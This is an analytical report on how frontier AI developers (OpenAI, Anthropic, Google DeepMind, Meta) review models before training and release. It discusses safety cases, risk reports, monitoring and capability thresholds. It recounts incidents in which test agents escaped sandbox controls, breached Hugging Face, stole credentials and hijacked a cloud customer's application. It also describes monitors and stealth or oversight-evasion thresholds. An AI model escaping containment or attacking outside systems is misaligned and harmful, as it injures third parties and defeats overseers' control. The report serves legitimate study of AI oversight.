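The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents broke through controls meant to keep them off the internet. At Anthropic and Meta, someone had accidentally left the models outside a sandbox, according to Not For Private Gain. Even a perfect assessment of the model would not have revealed that mistake, because it was in the test's set-up. A reviewer would have had to check the network connections before the test began, including those at an outside contractor.

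Contractors create a further problem if several developers use the same one. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, is a possible example, though there is little evidence. Dubach wrote in a personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, that OpenAI had described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. That links Irregular to at least one incident but does not show that it was at fault, or that it was the testing company in Meta's case.

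The risk from a shared supplier does not depend on those details. Suppose one contractor runs 50 tests for each of four developers and makes the same configuration error once for each. Each developer sees one failure in 50 and may put it down to bad luck. Inspecting its own contract and test set-up may not reveal the other three cases. Only someone with all 200 results can see that the same error happened four times. The contractor is best placed to notice the pattern but has a commercial reason not to disclose it.

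### The training pauses and mandatory monitoring

OpenAI began to widen its controls within days. It paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Fortune reported that day that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. Astra's suspected hacking abilities also contributed to the pause, and OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

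OpenAI's changes to monitoring were more permanent. It had previously focused monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and left some tests unmonitored. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

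Monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference that OpenAI monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, and it is only part of a training run, so the run's total compute rises by less than 20%. If inference took up 60% of a run's compute and OpenAI monitored all of that inference, the run would need 12% more compute.

OpenAI then replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but it is not an independent test, because OpenAI had used the same incident to improve the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

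An incident on 20 September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

In June, OpenAI staff saw agents misusing the research network but let the test continue. In September, the company halted work on its most capable models after one model accessed the internet to a limited extent. The halt covered training and evaluation and lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. Work resumed on 1 October with the models offline, The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the halt had hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

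### Safety cases and review at each stage

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, written on 28 September during that month's halt, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, so that review would come before danger appeared. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are written arguments with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour more complex.

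Six weeks later, the proposal had become a condition for running research jobs. OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). If Control Room fails, the jobs it controls stop too.

This moves review from whole models to individual experiments, and the July harm began in an individual experiment. ExploitGym would have needed an approved safety case under this rule. The protection depends on how good the safety cases are. In September, OpenAI treated full safety cases as a distant goal, so by November either it had made very quick progress or it was using the name for something less demanding. It is also unclear who approves the safety cases, and whether that person can refuse a project that senior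 researchers want.

OpenAI now uses safety cases for experiments alongside the review before each stage that it described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During training, the monitoring system automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop replaces the kind of judgement that on-call staff made in June. OpenAI said the July intrusion had shown that it could not rely on sandboxes alone, and it accepted that the additional evidence it now demands would slow its releases, IT之家 reported.

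### Who paid and who took part

OpenAI reported that the intrusion did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack, replace stolen credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The attack exposed some of its users' accounts or private files. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to launch further attacks. There seems to be no public estimate of what all this cost the outside organisations and their users.

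The test also harmed OpenAI, which lost research time, took on new security work and used computing for monitoring. It described the cost and delay to its frontier research as great. But OpenAI, unlike Hugging Face, could decide before the test how much to spend on safeguards.

JFrog, an outside company, may also have benefited. The agents had found previously unknown weaknesses in its software, and OpenAI reported them and helped check the repairs. JFrog's other customers are safer as a result, although a contained test could have brought the same benefit without attacking anyone.

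Hugging Face apparently had no part in any decision before the attack. It found the intrusion itself and disclosed it four days before OpenAI made the connection. It later helped OpenAI match the stolen credentials and published its own account. OpenAI has since engaged four outside evaluators, but their work concerns its models and safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have given organisations that its agents might attack any role in approving a test or a safety case.

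A developer cannot consult every company on the internet, and an early warning might reveal secrets about an unreleased model, but some likely targets are easier to identify. The agents went to Hugging Face because it hosted material related to the test. OpenAI could have given the company an emergency contact and a list of signs to watch for without disclosing much about the model.

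## Anthropic's Risk Reports and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the danger from its models and its activities as a whole. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether development and release can continue. The board usually sees the report after that decision, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on what its rivals are doing.

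These rules come from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company introduced it in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026 as version 3.0. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

The policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms from advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's existence. Anthropic writes that these "are not the only risks we consider important" and that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". The Usage Policy limits what customers may do with the models, and the research covers effects on jobs and elections, among other things. Neither is a procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

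Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers only a few threats because Anthropic thought that close attention to a few would produce better safeguards than thin coverage of many. It favours threats that are both likely and very damaging, that AI clearly makes worse, and that seem plausible given historical cases. Unlike OpenAI's criteria, these do not require a harm to be measurable or sudden, so large job losses could in principle qualify. But Anthropic also gives more weight to threats that arrive with little warning, and employment statistics would probably give warning of gradual job losses.

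One threat on the list does concern society as a whole. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power within and between countries.

### Separate plans for Anthropic and the industry

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends to every frontier developer. The company promotes the recommendations through its example, research and policy work, but does not promise to follow them if others don't. It argues that the total risk depends on several developers, so none of them can guarantee safety alone.

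| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all frontier developers | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
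| Well-resourced teams make novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and give policymakers recommendations | Show the same for well-resourced attackers | No forecast |
| AI systems sabotage the organisations that rely on them | Report on the systems' behaviour, monitoring and risk | Show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
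| AI automates research | Pursue security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and safeguards, and publish reports with outside review | Show that state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but guarantees no level of safety |

Anthropic's plan for automated research mostly lists work the company will do, whereas the recommendation describes a result, so Anthropic could finish every item and still not meet the recommendation. One item was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic completed a version of this for biological and chemical weapons on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That is useful progress, but it does not show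 that a hostile state would fail.

The recommendation is also much stricter about the developer's own staff and would require controls that even the chief executive could not easily get around.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals against which the company grades itself. The company says these are not "hard commitments", and it can change them. It says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it missed the target.

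### What a Risk Report contains

Each risk report covers every model Anthropic has released, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. For example, the August 2026 report discussed "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than Anthropic's best released model and which the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

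Each report must set out:

- the threats Anthropic considered and how it chose them
- the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour
- the safeguards and how well they work
- the risk that remains from each threat, and overall
- whether the benefits justify that risk, and why
- changes in safeguards, missed roadmap goals and decisions to use new models internally since the last report

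The review therefore covers the company, so a report can catch problems that a test of one model could miss. In August, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats with its bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the model with its filters on would not have revealed this.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, and staff may already be using the model by then. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, assessed a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found the overall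 risk very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic also admitted errors that it did not consider dangerous at that level of capability, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

### Who approves a report

Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may do next. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

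| Person or body | Role |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves relevant development and release decisions, interprets the policy and handles reports of breaches |
| Chief executive | Approves each Risk Report together with the officer |
| Board | Receives each report, approves changes to the policy and gets quarterly updates on alleged breaches |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives each report and regular briefings, can demand outside review and approves the choice of reviewers |
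| External reviewers | Publish their assessment of the report, but cannot stop a model |
| Employees | At least 200 see the full report, and all staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version |

The officer has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. But the officer works for the company, and the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

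Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Trust its powers over outside review and made the briefings a formal requirement, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of revisions. The Trust can ask for a public or private review of a whole report or of particular sections. In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the Trust had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

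These powers help the Trust find out what is happening, but they do not let it stop a release in ordinary circumstances. They also depend on the policy, which the board can change. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Nothing in the policy itself would prevent the board from removing the new powers.

### When outside review is compulsory

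Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that the omissions go that far.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

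Anthropic illustrates the second test with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic also clarifies in version 3.4 that the actual pace has to rise, so it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes.

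METR has reviewed the section on automated research in both the February and August reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had met the test for dramatic acceleration. METR's central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

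According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The documentation for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

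Both statements can be true, but together they make it unclear whether outside review is now compulsory even if the Trust does not ask for it. The policy makes this requirement depend on a particular model crossing the threshold, while Anthropic's announcement is about the company's progress. Read narrowly, the requirement has not taken effect because no existing model qualifies, but on a broader reading it now applies to any heavily redacted report. METR's reviews show that Anthropic sometimes accepts outside review before it has to, but a requirement would matter most when the company expected an unfavourable verdict.

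When the policy requires an outside review, the reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers must have no close personal ties to anyone there. They receive almost the entire report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer could therefore decide before the review is finished. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

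Reviewers may see more than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its separate study of the company's pace. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that concerned METR. Anthropic did consider its effect on rivals' behaviour here, but the decision was about what to publish rather than what to build.

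### Whether the reports count industry-wide risk and effects on rivals

The February report assesses both marginal risk and "absolute" risk, meaning the level of risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

This second measure fixes the main problem with marginal reasoning. In the earlier hypothetical example of five developers, each would have to report the full yearly risk of 1.4%, not just the 0.1 percentage points it added.

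The measure is a good test of whether Anthropic's practices would be safe if every company adopted them, but it does not estimate the risk from the companies that actually exist. For example, if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, five companies like it might create a risk of 0.5% while the five real companies create a risk of 1.4%. Anthropic's absolute figure would still be 0.5%.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and known weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The August report again covered both absolute and marginal risk. Axios reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, the company said that its arguments probably still supported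 the lower rating and that the change reflected uncertainty.

The February report considers some effects on rivals. Because some of Anthropic's rivals may use its models, one of the report's sabotage scenarios covers harm a model could do inside another AI developer. That harm would come from the model's behaviour and would not depend on competition between the companies.

The report also has a section on "acceleration dynamics", no more than two pages out of roughly 100. In its final assessment, Anthropic calls these dynamics a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its view that the risks are low. The executive summary repeats this view without the caveat, and its table of ratings has no entry for acceleration. The report spends about four pages on the benefits of Anthropic's position as a leading developer, including safety methods that others have adopted and the company's advice to governments.

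The policy adds requirements when Anthropic judges the absolute risk across the industry to be high but justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal contribution to that risk is small. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also set out any benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

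This approval is a real check because it takes the final decision away from the two people who normally make it. But Anthropic decides whether the role is "major", a word the policy does not define. The required analysis must also cover the benefits of advancing the frontier, but not the harm of pushing rivals to move faster. Anthropic could include that harm under "additional relevant factors", but the policy does not require it to.

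### Commitments about competitors

Appendix A of the policy makes some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
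| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In these commitments, Anthropic promises to strengthen its safeguards when rivals are careful, while OpenAI's clause on competitors allows it to weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless.

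The commitments don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and only some of them are careful. If three of Anthropic's four close rivals had excellent safeguards but the fourth did not, the second commitment would not apply. The first would not apply either, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead. Anthropic would still have to try to copy affordable improvements, but Appendix A would not require any delay. The company also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

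### The dropped pledge to pause

Before version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The original policy defined levels of capability and the protections needed at each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

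*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports one of Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company, that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. In response to Calvin, Amodei pointed to decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including delaying its Mythos model, using strict biological filters and supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. These examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but they do not replace a rule, set in advance, for when the company must stop.

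In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

A pause by Anthropic alone lowers total risk only if it removes more danger than it adds. Suppose Anthropic's models contribute 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster, while its research and example keep the risk from other companies 0.2 points lower. If Anthropic stopped and lost all that influence, the total would fall by 0.1 points. If its influence instead kept the other companies' risk 0.5 points lower, the total would rise by 0.2. The policy contains no estimate of either effect. Anthropic would also probably lose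 much less influence from a short pause than from leaving the industry.

A pause might slow the other companies too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field but believes a leader can also pull rivals towards safer practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. If a leader's progress speeds up its rivals, the policy's argument understates the value of that leader pausing. Amodei supports slowing AI development but still considers stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

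The critics are right that the commitment is weaker, even if Anthropic's prediction about a lone pause is correct. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and it promises in the policy to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that Appendix A does not cover. It used that freedom to postpone pretraining its next model until January, and it will extend the delay if its safety progress is insufficient by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The old policy would have required Anthropic to wait if its safeguards were inadequate, but now it can decide to go ahead unless it has a significant lead or all its close competitors have strong safety measures.

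## Google's launch review and AGI Futures Council

Google separates the decision to release a model from its thinking about the long-term effects of AI. The Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI division. The AGI Futures Council, whose members are senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term risks but has no stated power over releases. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes both bodies in a single paragraph.

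### The forum and the council

The Launch Review forum reviews models, and other groups review the applications that Google builds on them. A model in Google's Chrome browser may therefore face a second review as part of that product. The second review can catch dangers that a test of the model alone would miss, such as a web page with hidden instructions for an agent. But each review covers one launch, and Google does not describe any review of the combined effect of all its launches.

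The council has a much wider remit. Its topics include spreading the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), technical safety, ambitious scientific projects, and agreement on national and international standards. It could discuss job losses or a race between developers, and common standards are one of the few remedies for a race. But it only gives "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management. Some of its members also sit on the board or help run the company, and they could act on the advice in those roles.

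Google does not appear to have published the council's advice, the forum's membership or a list of models the forum refused. Gemini 4 missed its planned June 2026 launch, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*, but Google does not seem to have linked the delay to the forum.

It is unclear whether two older councils still operate. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, that analysed risks and recommended safety measures. It worked with the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, then senior director of responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

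Ten months later, Google's description of its governance mentioned neither council, though the company does not appear to have announced closing either one. King still worked on responsibility at Google DeepMind and co-signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), the post introducing the report. Legg became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for research and debate about AGI that Google launched in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, DeepMind Launch Institute To Examine Artificial General Intelligence, Says Report*. The institute has no reported role in approving models.

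The AGI Futures Council may have replaced the AGI Safety Council, since their subjects overlap. If so, managers and directors now do work that a scientist used to lead. The February description may already be out of date, because Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind in August, when Demis Hassabis became its chair.

### Capability levels and accepted risk

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the rules for the most dangerous capabilities. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, covers misuse by people and, in a single category, automated AI research and misalignment. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe".

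A review has five steps:

1. Staff identify the risks that a model could create.
2. They run "early warning evaluations" to judge how close the model is to each level. Alert thresholds just below the critical levels allow for progress before the next full assessment.
3. They add safeguards against misuse or misaligned behaviour, and protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft.
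4. They assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these measures. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case.
5. An unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The table shows when Google must make that decision. The security levels use a scale from RAND, a research organisation, where higher numbers mean protection against more capable attackers.

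| Level | What the model can do | Before external release? | Before high-risk internal use? | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, tracked | Help groups with low or medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Yes | No | None specified |
| Weapons, critical | Help the same groups enough to add to expected severe harm | Yes, with a safety case | No | 2+ |
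| Cyber, critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected severe harm | Yes, with a safety case | No | 2+ |
| Manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add to expected severe harm | Yes, with a safety case | No | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its setting and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | Yes | Yes | None specified |
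| Research acceleration, critical | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Yes, with a safety case | Yes, with a safety case | 3 |
| Research automation, critical | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Yes, with a safety case | Yes, with a safety case | 4 |

Google added manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier, partly because it thought the problem needed a response from society. Google's decision suggests that a developer can test one model's contribution to such a problem, although Google still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory.

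### What reaches internal use

A model that helps people make weapons is dangerous mainly when outsiders use it, and Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access limits are enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. But a model that can evade oversight may do as much damage inside the company as outside it, so the last three levels in the table also cover high-risk internal use, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. They do not cover ordinary use by employees.

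Google can continue training a model at any of these levels without a decision on residual risk, but it must still judge the security of the weights adequate. A capability test may not require such a decision either, because it does not clearly count as an external release or as high-risk internal use. Gemini's intrusions into three companies happened during a capability test.

Another gap is that Google promises a full capability assessment before a new model's first external release, but not before its first high-risk internal use. Google compares versions of a model during development and may run lighter tests on them. But if staff start using a new model for AI research before the full assessment, Google may not yet know that the model has reached a capability level that requires a decision.

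The acceleration threshold has a similar problem. A model reaches it only once it "has been used" to speed up AI development, so the internal use must come first. An alert threshold could give earlier warning if Google sets it well.

Google may also release a model externally to a small group of trusted testers without the full assessment, if the governance function accepts the residual risk.

### Safeguards that need the whole industry

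Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless every developer of similarly capable models adopts them. It applies this argument to the security of model weights. An attacker who cannot steal Google's model may be able to steal a rival's.

If five developers had equally dangerous models, and each had an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 41%. Reducing the risk to 1% at Google alone would lower that to 35%, while reducing it to 1% at all five would lower it to about 5%. Google is right that most of the benefit requires everyone to act, but acting alone would still prevent some thefts and might make it easier to demand the same standard of others.

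This passage describes a problem that no single developer can solve, but it adds nothing to the review. Reviewers do not have to ask whether a Google release would make rivals more or less likely to adopt a safeguard. The argument can also weaken Google's own standard, because the company may accept less security than it recommends if its protection matches that of similar models elsewhere.

### Structural risks from automated research

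Google includes automated AI research in its framework partly because it could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The framework links this capability to misuse, misalignment and "structural risks", a term its glossary does not define.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the danger that some countries or companies automate research much faster than others, which could destabilise international relations or concentrate economic power. Another danger is that AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. Google sets thresholds at which it thinks stronger safeguards are needed. It does not try to estimate these dangers numerically, because they are abstract and there is no historical data on them.

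Here the review covers system-level effects, since they are part of the reason for testing the model, but the safeguards mostly address other problems. Monitoring, audits and alignment training can make a model less likely to sabotage research or help an attacker. They would do little to limit the concentration of economic power if a well-behaved model put Google far ahead of everyone else. Strong security might even increase that concentration by restricting the capability to fewer organizations, although theft by a hostile group could be much worse.

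Google DeepMind has also published research on economies of interacting AI agents, but the framework has no capability level for the risks they create together.

### Marginal risk and the cost of safeguards

When Google DeepMind decides whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable, it can take other public models into account. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This narrows the review to the risk that the release itself adds.

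For misuse thresholds, Google compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI, so a model can still reach a critical level when every rival sells something similar. Rivals' models affect only the judgement of safeguards, as at OpenAI. But Google does not have to announce that it has relied on a rival's model, whereas OpenAI must do so when it lowers its requirements. Nor does Google have to seek special approval, which Anthropic requires when marginal risk plays a major role.

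Google's list of factors for residual risk from automated research and misalignment does not include rivals' models. This is sensible, since such dangers can add up across models. Google does make comparisons with rivals when it judges the security of the weights.

The framework gives more explicit weight to some wider benefits than to wider costs. Google says its safeguards should balance safety with innovation, and it recommends only moderate security for cyber capabilities partly because stronger protection would slow innovation. Google can also accept weaker security if the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The acceptance rules don't specifically require reviewers to count lost jobs or pressure on competitors against those benefits.

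### Who can block a release

The framework's governance section is one paragraph long and names no person or body. In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI criticised the section for not explaining who makes each decision, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The post welcomed the tracked levels and stronger security, but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

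Google does not appear to have replied directly. Its February report had already answered part of the criticism by naming the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The forum is probably the "governance function" for external releases, though the framework does not link the two. Who approves high-risk internal use is less clear, since an internal deployment may never go through a launch review. Neither document explains how staff can appeal a decision.

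The post also objected that the framework does not specify when outside experts must take part. Google used several outside experts for Gemini 3, including Apollo Research, and gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access. These arrangements give outsiders some ability to check Google's findings, but the framework does not require Google to repeat them for every model.

### The reviews of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

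Google DeepMind published its review of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, under version 3.0 of the framework. The model reached no critical level, and Google judged it acceptable for release.

The cyber result was the closest to a threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set but fully solved none of the 13 in a newer one. These results were enough to reach the alert threshold, so Google kept its cyber safeguards in place. On tests related to misalignment, the model solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Its overall score for AI research was well below the alert threshold.

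To assess weapons risks, Google combined written questions, experts' attempts to extract dangerous help, outside tests and early results from a laboratory trial with novices. The trial used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro mainly saved time and rarely gave enough new detail to help an attacker.

The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered the weapons alert under the previous framework. Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger it under the revised one, although it did better on some biology tests. Google said the revised framework measured real-world harm more accurately. This may be true, since a model can know more biology without being much more useful to an attacker, but the change of framework makes the two results hard to compare. Google kept its weapons safeguards as a precaution.

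The October 2026 review of Gemini 4 Argon was 217 pages long. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyber attacks and biological weapons, and the tracked level for stealth. The word "approaching" is awkward because the framework requires a safety case only once a model has reached a critical level.

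The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google began a limited release of the model on 30 September, starting with trusted cybersecurity defenders. A phased release gives Google time to improve its safeguards before most customers can use the model.

Google also went beyond the model itself in the Argon review by adding an assessment of how far AI had automated research inside Google DeepMind. It added assessments of loss of control and its models' alignment too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, but said that AI was automating some parts with people still involved.

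These assessments depend heavily on judgement. thezvi thinks relying on judgement can work in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one whose leaders only want to look safe. He considers the major developers' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

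## Other developers and outside assessments of internal review

Meta has published who approves its most capable models, and Microsoft reviews individual uses of AI as well as models. xAI has disclosed little about who makes its release decisions. Two outside groups have graded developers' arrangements, mostly from public documents. Other researchers want auditors or evaluators to look inside the companies, and two developers allowed this in 2026.

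### Review at Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta's chief AI officer oversees the testing of a frontier model and the decision to release it. The rules are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Staff usually first test a version of the model without its safeguards. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then rate the danger, and the rating determines which protections the model needs. Once staff have added these protections and assessed the remaining risk, either official can approve the model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards.

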